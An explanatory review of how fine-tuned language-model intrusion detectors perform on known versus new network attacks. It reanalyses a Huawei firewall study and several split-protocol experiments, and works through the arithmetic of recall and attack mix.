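# Fine-Tuned Language Models for Intrusion Detection and Their Failure on New Attacks

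## What a fine-tuned detector does and what counts as a new attack

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches network traffic or logs and raises an alarm at signs of attack. Some recent systems use a language model, often BERT (a text-reading neural network that Google released in 2018) or one of its relatives. Developers train the model further on labelled traffic until it can sort benign events from malicious ones. The model does this well for kinds of attack in the training data but much worse for other kinds, as Bui, Boffa and colleagues found in *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection* (2024).

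Most deployed systems still rely on signatures, which are rules or fingerprints drawn from attacks already analysed, such as a known bad address, a domain name or a file hash. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Feng and Sakurai, 2025) credits this method with high accuracy and few false alarms on known threats, and lists its failure to detect unknown ones as the main weakness. Signatures do catch some new attacks. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) recounts an experiment in which Snort, a widely used signature tool, caught 17% of 183 attacks that its rules did not cover. Anomaly-based detection instead models normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. *Large Language Models for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) dates this approach to the mid-1990s and notes that its false alarms often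 overwhelmed analysts. Of the best-known open-source tools, Snort and Suricata rely mainly on signatures while Zeek adds anomaly detection, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025). Fine-tuned language models belong to a group of learned detectors that train on labelled examples of both benign and malicious traffic and fit a boundary between them.

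### From a network event to a verdict

The raw material is usually either a payload, meaning the content that packets carry, or a flow, a record that summarises one network connection by its duration, packet and byte counts, protocol and flags. A language model accepts only text, so somebody has to write the event out. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, turned each flow into a string of FEATURE=value pairs for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. A shortened record in that format, with invented values, looks like this:

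```
PROTOCOL=6 IN_PKTS=14 IN_BYTES=2180 OUT_PKTS=11 OUT_BYTES=3046
```

Protocol 6 is TCP, the usual protocol for web pages and remote logins. Bui and colleagues instead gave BERT the packet payloads as text, along with the 5-tuple (source and destination address, source and destination port, protocol). When an event spanned several packets, they joined the payloads.

A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but a number like 3046 may be split into two or more, so the model doesn't receive it as a quantity. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the rest of a long payload is cut off. If the malicious part is in the text that was cut, the detector has no evidence of the attack.

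The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-sized BERT and RoBERTa. Its layers repeatedly mix information between these vectors, so the vector for "2180" comes to depend on the "IN_BYTES" before it and on the rest of the record. Models of this type are called encoders because they output vectors rather than new text. For classification, developers generally use the final vector of a special marker at the start of the input as a summary of the whole event.

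On top sits a small classification layer. It multiplies the summary vector $h$ by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class, which gives one raw score $z_k$ per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores are 0.5 for "benign" and 3.0 for "attack", softmax converts them to probabilities of about 8% and 92%, and the detector raises an alarm. The probabilities always sum to one over a list of classes that the developers fixed before training, so the detector cannot answer "none of these", which matters a good deal when new attacks arrive.

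The classes a detector chooses from vary between papers. Atif and Ali used two, benign and attack. Bui and colleagues used five levels of severity: successful attack; virus, trojan or worm; unsuccessful attempt; false alarm by the IDS; and other. In both cases, an attack type that was absent from training still has a correct class, which the detector can in principle choose. But if the classes are the names of attack types, there is no correct class for a type missing from the list. Results from these two set-ups are not comparable, even when both are described as results on "unseen attacks".

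### What pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA each contribute

Pretraining sets the encoder's starting weights. BERT's developers hid words in a very large body of text and trained the network to predict them from the context on both sides, which requires no human labels. The resulting vectors reflect how words relate to their surroundings, but the model has not learned "attack" as a category to assign. Feng and Sakurai also point out that flows, binary payloads and IP addresses differ greatly from natural language. A web request containing a readable database command is presumably much closer to BERT's pretraining text than a row of byte counts is.

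Fine-tuning is the stage that uses labels. The developers add a new classification layer, run labelled events through the model, and adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one event is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.08 if the flow was an attack and about 2.6 if it was benign. The weights therefore change much more after a confident mistake than after a confident correct prediction.

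Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, about 110 million in BERT's case. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Where the model had a weight matrix $W$, it now uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, the rank, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries; at rank 8 the two added matrices have 12,288 between them. Atif and Ali used rank 8 with $\alpha = 16$ on three sets of matrices in the model's attention layers, and ended up training about 0.82% of all parameters. This saves memory and computation. It does nothing to widen the range of attacks in the training data, and under both methods the labelled examples are the only source of the boundary between benign and malicious.

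### Two meanings of "zero-day"

Papers on learned detectors often report results on "zero-day attacks". Someone from a security team who reads that phrase will probably misunderstand it.

In security, the term "zero-day" concerns a flaw in a product, regardless of any detector's training data. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability in hardware, firmware or software. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a vulnerability as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public, and they found 90 for 2025. An attack on a publicly known but unpatched flaw could therefore meet Google's definition but not NIST's.

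In machine learning, the term concerns exactly that. Sarhan and colleagues state it formally. Given benign traffic $b$ and attack classes $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they train on

$$\{b, a_1, \dots, a_n\} \setminus \{a_z\}$$

so that one class $a_z$ is missing, and then test on all of them. The missing class stands in for a zero-day. Bui and colleagues likewise apply the word to attack names that first appear after the training period, and equate it with "out-of-distribution" (OOD), meaning data from a different distribution than the training data.

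It is clearer to keep "zero-day" for flaws without a fix, and to call an attack new to a detector if the training data had no examples of the attack's class and known if it had some. The same attack can therefore be new to one detector and known to another.

In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 937 distinct zero-day records covering about twenty years and concluded that the novelty usually lies in the flaw, while the attack itself follows familiar patterns. Their example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a very common Java logging library. Attackers could supply text that made the library fetch and run code from elsewhere. Running code remotely on a victim's machine is an old goal, but doing it through a logging tool was unexpected, even though the flaw had existed for more than eight years.

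The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the total of 937 records suggests. Two of the three collections list only software flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure, so they could hardly have turned up anything else. The judgement about whether behaviour was new rests mainly on the third collection, which holds 42 incidents. An attack with a familiar goal can also produce unfamiliar traffic. The lookup string that triggered Log4Shell would have been unlike the training data of a payload classifier trained the month before, whatever the attacker wanted to do next. Jibunoh and colleagues add that many real zero-day attacks look statistically normal, which is a problem for anomaly detection and possibly for other methods that rely on traffic.

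### Three cases

Mirai is malware that takes over routers, cameras and similar devices and uses them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target at once. SC Media's *Novel Mirai-based DDoS botnet exploits 0-days to infect routers and security cameras* covers research by the internet company Akamai on attackers who used previously unknown flaws to build a Mirai-based botnet called InfectedSlurs. This is a zero-day attack by any security definition, but only part of it is likely to be new to a detector whose training data included Mirai. The detector could miss the request that exploits the router, which may resemble nothing in that data, and still detect the flood that the router later sends, which may look like the Mirai traffic it was trained on.

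Password guessing against SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, is the reverse case. It is well over a decade old and needs no software flaw, so there is nothing to patch, but it can still be new to a detector. Atif and Ali compared two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose attack labels barely overlap. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has a class for SSH brute force, while UNSW-NB15 has classes such as Exploits, Fuzzers, Reconnaissance and Worms but none for brute force. For a detector trained on UNSW-NB15, one of the most routine attacks on the internet is therefore a "zero-day" in the machine-learning sense. Many benchmark results labelled "zero-day" involve attacks that are years old and are unseen only because of how the data was split.

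Variants of a known tool are harder to classify as known or new. In March 2026, Akamai saw attackers spreading a Mirai variant called "tuxnokill" through an already public flaw in old D-Link routers. According to Security Affairs' *Mirai Botnet exploits CVE-2025-29635 to target legacy D-Link routers*, the malware keeps standard Mirai strings but encodes its contents with a simple key. A month later, The Hacker News (2026) covered another variant, Nexcorium, which spread through a known flaw in digital video recorders. Neither is a zero-day, but both count as new if every variant has its own label, and as altered versions of a known attack if they share the label "Mirai". *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on detecting change in security data, calls a slightly altered variant of known malware "in-class" drift and a newly discovered class "out-class" drift.

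How finely attacks are labeled can make a test on new attacks easy or hard. Bui and colleagues' data contains 2,500 distinct attack names, so an unseen name may belong to a near-copy of an attack in the training data. But under a broad label such as "denial of service", a flood that works in a completely different way from those in training still counts as known. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim about new attacks unless they know whether the attacks were new by name, by class or at some other level.

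### Four ways traffic can change

Several changes can worsen a detector's performance after training, including the arrival of a new class. Let $x$ be the event as the detector receives it and $y$ its correct label. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, distinguishes three changes in terms of probabilities.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs. It occurs, for example, when a company adopts a new video-call service and its benign traffic gains many long, heavy flows. Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, the class frequencies. Attacks make up 3.98% of flows in Atif and Ali's version of UNSW-NB15 and 11.95% in their version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so moving from the first to the second triples the attack rate, whatever else differs. Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the meaning of a given input. If criminals take over a formerly harmless update server,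 a connection to it can look the same as before but should now trigger an alarm.

A new class doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its appearance is technically label shift, since its frequency rises from zero and so changes $p(y)$, but the usual correction, reweighting the classes, can't work for a class with no examples. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), also on malware, treats this case separately and notes that a model will misclassify a new family even without covariate or label shift.

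Terminology is inconsistent across papers. *FARM* (2026) uses "label drift" to mean the emergence of new malware families, which is not what *ADAPT* means by "label shift". Security papers often call all of these changes "concept drift". "Attack drift" is a narrower and more useful term for changes over time in the kinds of attacks that occur and what they look like, including the arrival of new classes.

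### The basic metrics

Plain accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. On a dataset with 3.98% attacks, a program that labels everything benign is 96% accurate but detects no attacks. The measures below avoid this problem in different ways. TP and FN are the numbers of attacks the detector flags and misses, respectively, and FP and TN are the numbers of benign events it flags and passes.

- Detection rate, or recall: the share of attacks that the detector flags, $TP/(TP+FN)$.
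- False-positive rate (FPR): the share of benign traffic that the detector flags, $FP/(FP+TN)$.
- Balanced accuracy: recall for each class, averaged with equal weight; Bui and colleagues call it "weighted accuracy".
- Macro-F1: the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a class's predictions that are right) and recall, calculated for each class and averaged with equal weight.
- AUROC: the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen benign event, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

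## A five-month firewall test: steady on known attacks, far worse on new ones

Bui and colleagues, most of them at the network-equipment maker Huawei, tested detectors on alarms from working firewalls at Huawei and its customers between 26 May and 10 October 2023. They kept the 2.06 million events for which a firewall had saved at least one packet with a payload. These came from 232 applications, but five (HTTP, DNS, SMB, HTTPS and UDP) produced 88% of the events.

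Each event has a name that describes what the firewall detected. Some of the 2,500 names describe attacks, such as "OS Command Injection in HTTP Request Parameter". Others are more like notes about activity. The second most common name, "ISC BIND VERSION Request", refers to a query for the version of the software a name server runs, and only 0.03% of those events count as malicious.

The detector has to predict the severity that an existing alert system gave each event. In that system, a firewall raises an alert when traffic matches a known fingerprint, and it stores the packets as evidence. A cloud service then assigns the severity. Human operators review part of the alerts, usually the most severe first, and sometimes downgrade them. A detector that scores well has therefore learned to reproduce this system's verdicts from the packets.

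The five severity classes differ greatly in size. There are 787 successful attacks, about 101,000 false alarms, about 199,000 events classed as "other", and roughly 1.76 million malware events and failed attempts combined. Each class makes up a fifth of balanced accuracy, so poor performance on one class can lower the score by up to 20 points.

### One random split and two dates in August

The random split puts events from all five months into both the training and the test data. Bui and colleagues set aside a fifth of the events for testing, 411,626 in all. They thinned the rest to a more balanced sample with at least one example of every combination of name, application and severity. That left 17,174 events for training and 4,294 for validation, which is used to choose between models and decide when to stop training. They also ensured that no events with the same source and payload appeared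 on both sides of the split. The training data therefore covers nearly every kind of event in the test data, including kinds that first appeared in October.

The other two splits use earlier traffic for training and later traffic for testing. One trains on the 82 days up to 15 August and tests on the 56 days after it, while the other trains on the 88 days up to 21 August and tests on the remaining 50. Both have about 42,000 training events after similar thinning, and nobody retrained the models during the test period. The researchers chose these dates because the traffic changed sharply between them. They regard the later split as a mild stress test and the earlier one as a worst case, whose test data contains "radically different zero-day attacks", meaning new event names.

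The simplest method tested is retrieval. It stores every training event as a vector and gives each incoming event the severity of the training event whose vector is closest. No model learns from the labels, so retrieval shows roughly how well a detector can do by looking up the most similar past case.

The classical models use TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data. The researchers tried more than 50 combinations of settings and models, the latter including random forests, support vector machines and gradient boosting, and kept the combination that did best on the validation data. They fine-tuned BERT for up to 60 passes through the training events, with a loss that gave rare classes more weight, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

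In some runs, the classical models and BERT also received the firewall's event name as text. This setup is meant for assisting an existing IDS, since a detector that replaced the IDS would not have the event name.

### The scores

The table gives balanced accuracy. The figures for BERT and the classical models are means over four runs, and those for retrieval are medians over 50 resamples of the test results. The last column is the difference between the two time splits, in percentage points.

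| Method | Input | Random split | After 21 August | After 15 August | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, larger embedding model | Payload + 5-tuple | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.623 | 19.6 |
| Retrieval, smaller embedding model | Payload + 5-tuple | 0.817 | 0.788 | 0.614 | 17.4 |
| Best classical model | Payload | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.604 | 18.1 |
| BERT | Payload | 0.841 | 0.868 | 0.687 | 18.1 |
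| Best classical model | Payload + 5-tuple | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 20.0 |
| BERT | Payload + 5-tuple | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.728 | 18.9 |
| Best classical model | Payload + event name | 0.877 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 20.4 |
| BERT | Payload + event name | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.769 | 18.9 |
| Best classical model | All three | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.744 | 19.5 |
| BERT | All three | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.791 | 19.1 |

Given the payload and 5-tuple, the most information a replacement IDS would have, BERT scores 0.882 on the random split, 0.917 on traffic after 21 August and 0.728 on traffic after 15 August. Bui and colleagues conclude that performance stays satisfactory on known attacks even months after training, but can drop a lot when new attacks arrive.

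BERT unexpectedly does better on future events than on a random sample, probably because the training set for the 21 August split is two and a half times as large and the test events are different. The random split is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much a detector's performance declines over time. Comparing the two time splits is fairer.

BERT beat the best classical model in 45 of 48 paired runs, by five points on average. Its lead was only 0.4 points on the random split with payload and 5-tuple, where it won two of four runs. The 95% confidence interval for the average lead is four to six points, but all the runs use one dataset, so a builder can infer little from it about other networks or the later comparisons with tree models. BERT was also much slower, classifying 181 events a second in batches of 20, while the classical models classified 13,700 a second on 104 processor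 cores. The researchers therefore suggest keeping models that need more computation for the harder cases.

Including the event name raises BERT's score after 21 August from 0.917 to 0.982. A replacement IDS wouldn't have that name, so the researchers tried supplying the name of the most similar stored event instead. In a single run, this raised BERT's score from 0.914 to 0.915 after 21 August and from 0.727 to 0.731 after 15 August. The gain is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, although the researchers call it consistent.

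### Larger models and other pretraining

Bui and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to classify events from a prompt, without fine-tuning. On 100 events, 20 per class, GPT-4 scored 0.45 and the other four models scored between 0.27 and 0.33, where guessing would score 0.20. GPT-4 labelled half of the events as successful attacks. Adding the event name made the results worse, because the models then mistook more false alarms for real attacks. These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how well prompting works today.

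Among fine-tuned models, size made no visible difference. GPT-2 performed 0.1% worse than BERT (110 million weights) with 124 million weights, 3.3% worse with 355 million and 1.2% worse with 1.5 billion. Mistral, with 7 billion, matched BERT. The researchers call the largest models overkill for this task.

That may well be right, but the test was too small to rank the models. The researchers trained each model once and scored it on 10,000 of the 411,626 test events. If they drew those events at random, only about four would have been successful attacks, and misclassifying one would lower balanced accuracy by five points.

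The pretraining comparison used the full random test set and gave the models only the payload. UniXcoder, pretrained on program code as well as text, gained 1.1% over BERT, and SecureBERT, pretrained on security writing, gained 0.7%. BERT's score on this input had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across runs, so neither gain is strong evidence that the different pretraining helped.

BigBird, which reads up to 4,096 tokens compared with BERT's 512, lost 8.3%. The researchers think this suggests that the decisive information is in the first packet. The loss could equally come from BigBird's sparser attention, in which each token exchanges information with only some of the others, because the experiment changed both the input length and the attention method at once.

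All of these comparisons used the random split. A model with more weights or better pretraining could tie with BERT on that split and still do better on events unlike its training data, but nobody compared the models on events from after 15 August. The results therefore don't show that a small model is enough for detecting new attacks.

### One harmless alert may explain the August drop

The differences in the last column of the table are suspiciously similar. Nine of the ten rows drop by roughly 18 to 20 points between the two time splits, and the tenth drops by 17.4, even though the methods include a nearest-neighbour lookup, a word-count model and a fine-tuned language model, which have little in common. If a broad mix of unfamiliar attacks were the cause, the better methods should recover at least some of the loss.

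A detector loses exactly 20 points if its recall on one class falls from 1 to 0. The "IDS false alarm" class changed drastically in those days. Most of its events arrived between 15 and 19 August, so they are in the test data of the earlier split and the training data of the later one.

About 95,000 of the class's 101,000 events were also the same alert, "SSL Certificate Signed Using Weak Hashing Algorithm". All of these date from August or September, according to *Language Models and Cybersecurity* (Boffa, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's two lead authors. Training data up to 15 August therefore contained only a few thousand false alarms, and probably few or none of this kind.

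The scores are consistent with the detectors missing nearly every example of that class. A detector with perfect recall on four classes and zero recall on the fifth would score 0.800, and the best method after 15 August scores 0.791.

That best result, BERT with all three inputs, allows a tighter estimate. After 21 August its five recalls add up to $5 \times 0.982 = 4.91$. No recall can exceed 1, so the four classes other than false alarms must account for at least 3.91 of that. After 15 August the five add up to $5 \times 0.791 = 3.955$. If the other four classes held steady, recall on false alarms was at most

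$$3.955 - 3.91 = 0.045$$

or less than 5%.

The retrieval experiment provides a separate clue. Bui and colleagues checked how often the true event name was among the three most similar stored events. With the larger embedding model, it was for 72.1% of the 406,449 events after 21 August and 63.8% of the 575,414 events after 15 August. That leaves about 113,000 and 208,000 failures, respectively. The difference, about 95,000, equals the number of certificate alerts.

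The match is this close partly by luck, since the two stored collections differ and need not fail on the same later events. Still, it implies that there were few failures on other new names during those six days. The 63.8% also limits how new the worst-case test was. Retrieval cannot return a name that is not in the store, so at least that share of the test events had names from the training period.

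Macro-F1 supports the same conclusion. For BERT with payload and 5-tuple, it was 0.869 after 21 August and 0.576 after 15 August, a gap of 29 points. One class can account for at most 20 of those points. But if BERT misclassified some 95,000 certificate alerts, they would have lowered precision in the classes it assigned them to, which could plausibly account for the rest.

It also counts against the main alternative explanation, a sharp drop in recall on successful attacks. Such a drop could lower balanced accuracy by 20 points too, but the whole dataset has only 787 successful-attack events, so misclassifying them would barely have reduced the precision of the larger classes.

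This is an inference from averages. Recall for each class would confirm or refute it, but Bui and colleagues don't publish those figures for the time splits in the article or its appendices, and Boffa doesn't add them in the thesis. Smaller losses across all five classes could produce the same balanced accuracy, though it would then be a coincidence that every method lost about a fifth.

Tenable's *SSL Certificate Signed Using Weak Hashing Algorithm*, the security company's description of a scanner check with the same name, explains that the alert means a server's certificate relies on an outdated algorithm such as MD5 or SHA-1. An attacker could exploit this to forge a certificate and impersonate the server. The alert reports a weakness in the server's setup and can appear when no attacker is present. In the firewall data, 0.0% of these events count as malicious.

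Tenable nevertheless rates the finding as high severity, whereas the firewall's cloud service classified it as a false alarm. Both judgements are reasonable for their purposes. But because the label reflects how one monitoring system treats such events, a model with good general knowledge of security could mislabel the alert even when given its name. This may be why the event name, so useful elsewhere, did not prevent BERT's performance from falling after 15 August.

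The 0.728 score doesn't measure the share of attacks detected, so the detector may have caught as large a share as before and still lost 19 points. The harm to a security team depends on how it labelled the certificate alerts. Labelling them "other" would be a nuisance at most, while labelling them "successful attack" would have sent analysts tens of thousands of false emergencies in under a week. The detector probably did fail badly on something new, but the published scores don't show how well it recognises new attacks.

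### Further limits of the evidence

Moving the split date by six days gave the later detector six more days of training data and removed about 169,000 events from its test set. Scoring both detectors only on events after 21 August would have separated the two effects. If the earlier detector did almost as well on those events, the whole performance loss would come from the six days between the splits. If it did much worse, the extra training data would have helped for weeks afterwards.

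"Months after training" also overstates the test period, which is a single 50-day window with most of the events near its start. By the researchers' counts, only about 60,000 events in the dataset fall after the middle of September, so roughly 85% of the test events after 21 August come from the first three and a half weeks. The results do show that a detector can stay useful for several weeks without retraining. Separating the effect of elapsed time from that of new attacks requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed.

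The firewall's rules limit the study in another way. The data includes only events that triggered a rule, so it leaves out any attack the rules missed. Even the "new" attacks after 15 August were new only to BERT, because the firewall already recognised them. The data also leaves out ordinary traffic, since even the benign events looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert. It therefore can't be used to measure the false-positive rate on everyday browsing or file transfers, which would make up most of the traffic for a detector meant to replace the firewall.

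Using event names to measure novelty doesn't help either, because a new name can belong to a harmless event, such as the certificate alert. Bui and colleagues do not report a separate score for events with new names, or for the malicious ones among them. Either score would have been more direct evidence than an average over a test set in which most names were old.

Boffa also questions the good scores. He suspects that the specialised models owe part of their success to easy patterns in the data that encourage memorisation and do not carry over to other settings. In the next chapter, he states more firmly that shortcut problems affect these findings.

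He does not identify the shortcuts, but the addresses in the 5-tuple are an obvious candidate because some kinds of event involve very few machines. The firewall data has only 13 destination addresses for failed Telnet logins with weak passwords and 131 for the certificate alert. A model could learn to associate those addresses with a severity class. Adding the 5-tuple raised BERT's score by four to five points on every split, which the researchers attributed to useful information such as port numbers. They did not test ports and addresses separately.

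Outsiders cannot check these results, because the data come from customers' networks and Bui and colleagues did not have clearance to release the events or the weights of the fine-tuned models. They were looking into publishing a curated fraction of the data. A much smaller release, a five-by-five table of true against predicted classes for the 15 August test, would be enough to answer the main open question.

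## Why detection of known attacks lasts and detection of new ones fails

A trained detector can do worse later because time has passed or because it meets attacks that weren't in its training data. Most tests change both at once. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint from June, changed them separately. It used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public recording of ten days of staged attacks and normal activity on a test network. After cleaning, the dataset held 875,951 flows in fifteen classes, one benign and fourteen malicious.

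The models were a random forest (many decision trees that vote), LightGBM (trees added one after another to correct earlier errors) and a small neural network. All three learn a boundary from labelled examples, as a fine-tuned BERT does, though none is a language model. Each had to assign every flow to a class. The researcher kept the models, features and settings fixed and changed only how the data was split into 60% for training and 40% for testing.

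The random split ignores time. The within-class time split trains on the earliest 60% of each class and tests on the latest 40%, so every class appears in both the training and test sets, and its test flows are later than its training flows. The single cut sorts the whole recording by time and tests on the last 40%, regardless of which classes it contains. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | Random split | Within-class time split | Single cut |
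|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| LightGBM | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 |

When tested on later traffic of the same classes, the random forest lost two points and LightGBM about one, while the neural network gained a point. With the single cut, every model lost more than 75 points. Both time-based splits test on later flows, but only the single cut removes classes, so the missing classes must account for nearly all of the loss. To check for leaks, the researcher also trained on shuffled labels, and macro-F1 fell to 0.065, about what guessing among fifteen classes would give.

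Seven attack classes, including the flooding tools HOIC and LOIC-UDP, were missing from the training side of the single cut. The random forest's recall on all seven was necessarily zero, because the models could only assign classes they had seen in training. More importantly, the random forest appears to have labeled these flows "benign", since its predictions were nearly constant and its false-positive rate was 0.0011, or about one benign flow in 900.

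The random forest's weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size, is consistent with this reading. It was 0.051. A classifier that labeled every flow benign would get the same score if 17% of the test flows were benign, and 18% of the flows in the whole dataset are benign.

The single cut between days is extreme because different attacks ran on different days of the recording. It removes whole attack families from training and leaves few known attacks, if any, to test on. On a real network, older attacks such as last month's password guessing usually continue alongside new ones. The researcher therefore presents the cut as a deliberate worst case.

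The same timetable inflates the results of the within-class time split. If an attack ran on only one day, its "later" flows come from later that day, often from the same run of the same tool. The experiment therefore shows that detection gets little worse over a few hours or days, but not how much worse it would get over a year.

One could also object that zero recall was guaranteed for the missing classes because the detector had to name them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) avoids this problem by using detectors that classify traffic only as "attack" or "benign". Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, an older five-day recording, and set each detector's alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. Three models trained on earlier flows from each attack family caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of later flows from the same families. When Zaro removed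 a family from training, average detection of that family was between 18% and 70%, depending on the model, even though the detectors didn't have to name it.

### Where a new attack lands

The total cross-entropy loss is a sum over training examples. For one example, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score $z_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that class and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Each training step therefore raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others, for inputs like that example. No term in the sum concerns inputs unlike any example. Two detectors can have the same training loss and give opposite answers there.

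Softmax shares out the full probability among the listed classes even for an unfamiliar input, so the detector can be very confident about traffic unlike anything in its training data. A toy detector with a single input makes this visible. Suppose it learns from ordinary browsing and from floods that send thousands of packets per flow, and ends up with this attack probability for a flow of $n$ packets:

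$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = 3(\log_{10} n - 3)$$

This is softmax for two classes, with $s$ as the difference between their raw scores. A flood of 10,000 packets gets an attack probability of 95%, and a web download of 300 packets gets 17%. If someone then starts guessing SSH passwords in flows of about 20 packets, each flow gets an attack probability of 0.6%.

The detector is more confident about the password guessing than about the download, although its training data had plenty of downloads and no password guessing. In this model, confidence depends on which side of the decision boundary an input falls and how far it is from that boundary. Distance from the training data doesn't lower confidence, so a score of 99.4% "benign" doesn't mean the detector was trained on many such flows.

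The classification layer in a fine-tuned BERT works the same way, but on a summary vector of 768 numbers instead of one packet count. Fine-tuning also changes the vector itself, and the training objective favors only differences that help separate the training classes. If a new attack differs from normal traffic by, say, a long series of short failed logins, and nothing in training depended on that pattern, the flow's vector may barely reflect it and can end up close to the vectors of ordinary logins.

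Models probably misclassify new attacks as benign so often because benign traffic is usually the largest and most varied class. An attack class may come from one tool run with one set of options and occupy a small region of the feature space. A model that draws a tight boundary around each such region classifies everything else as benign.

Detection of new attacks doesn't always fail, though. Souza, Pontes and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Open Set Energy-based Flow Classifier for Network Intrusion Detection*, removed one attack class at a time from CIC-IDS2017 and recorded how ordinary classifiers labeled the missing attacks. A decision tree mostly labeled them benign. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes, more often labeled them as some other attack, which is good enough for a team that only needs an alarm.

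The support vector machine was also the worst of the compared models at classifying known traffic. With all classes in training, its macro-F1 was 0.490, against 0.731 for the decision tree, and its F1 on benign traffic was 0.902, against 0.994. Some of its success at detecting attacks left out of training may come from labeling more traffic of every kind as an attack. Still, the models' ranking on known attacks did not reliably predict their ranking on left-out ones, so a builder who picks the model with the best ordinary test score could easily pick one that lets new attacks through.

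### New attacks that resemble old ones

If a new attack has features close to those of a known attack, the same mechanism helps the defender. The flow falls on the attack side of the boundary and the detector raises an alarm, though it may mislabel the attack.

Zaro measured the difference between the two situations largely unintentionally. The original plan was to use altered copies of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and to test on attack families missing from training only to check those stand-ins. The alterations changed up to 42 features that an attacker can control, such as packet sizes and timing, and at most roughly doubled the value of a typical one. Four detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attacks even under the most damaging alterations, but their average detection rate for families missing from training was between 22.8% and 76.2%.

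The altered copies failed as stand-ins for new attacks because they stayed near the attacks they came from. A good score on them is useful to a team worried about an attacker who adjusts a known tool to avoid detection, but it is very weak evidence that the detector would catch a different tool. Zaro also notes that Sarhan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which detectors caught most attack classes left out of training but failed on those whose features differed markedly from the training attacks.

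Detection depends on how closely a new attack resembles known ones in the features the detector receives, which can differ a lot from how closely a security analyst would say they resemble each other. Half of the fourteen attack classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are denial-of-service attacks, including HOIC and LOIC-UDP, so the training side of the single cut probably included some similar attacks. The random forest still missed both. The same researcher also trained a random forest to separate DDoS floods from benign traffic in that dataset, then applied it to DDoS floods recorded in 2019. It labelled almost everything benign. Both recordings had the label "DDoS", but their packet lengths, timing and rates were very different.

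An organisation can't tell from a list of attack names which new attacks its detector will catch. For example, an attack on an unfamiliar web application may be new to both a payload classifier and a flow classifier. The payload classifier may still flag the request if it contains the same readable database commands as older attacks. A flow classifier that gets only packet counts and durations could miss it, because those may look normal.

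### How the mix of attacks sets the score

These two detection rates are enough to explain why a detector can look healthy for months and then fail abruptly. Take $N$ attacks, and let $p$ be the share that is new to the detector. There are $(1-p)N$ known attacks, of which it flags a share $r_{\text{known}}$, and $pN$ new ones, of which it flags a share $r_{\text{new}}$. Adding the flagged attacks and dividing by $N$ gives

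$$r = (1-p)\,r_{\text{known}} + p\,r_{\text{new}}$$

For example, a detector might realistically have recall of 0.98 for known attacks and 0.25 for new ones. Zaro's convolutional network, a neural network that scans for local patterns, had recall of 0.999 and 0.258 on the random split.

| Share of attacks that are new | Overall recall | Share of missed attacks that are new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.973 | 27% |
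| 10% | 0.907 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.615 | 97% |

The detector misses most new attacks from the first day, but overall recall barely falls while those attacks are rare. When 1% of attacks are new, overall recall is only 0.7 points lower than when none are, even though the detector misses three quarters of the new attacks and they make up more than a quarter of everything it misses. A team that confirms 500 attacks a month could not reliably notice this drop, since chance alone moves a recall of 0.98 by about 0.6 points either way in a sample of that size.

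The share can also jump, because it is measured in events, not kinds of attack. If a single new flooding tool produces as many flows as all other attacks together, $p$ goes from near zero to 50% in an afternoon and overall recall falls to 0.615, even though the detection rate for each attack is unchanged. The firewall data contained a similar jump, although a harmless certificate alert caused it. In the single cut of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, nearly all test attacks were new, so overall recall was close to recall on new attacks.

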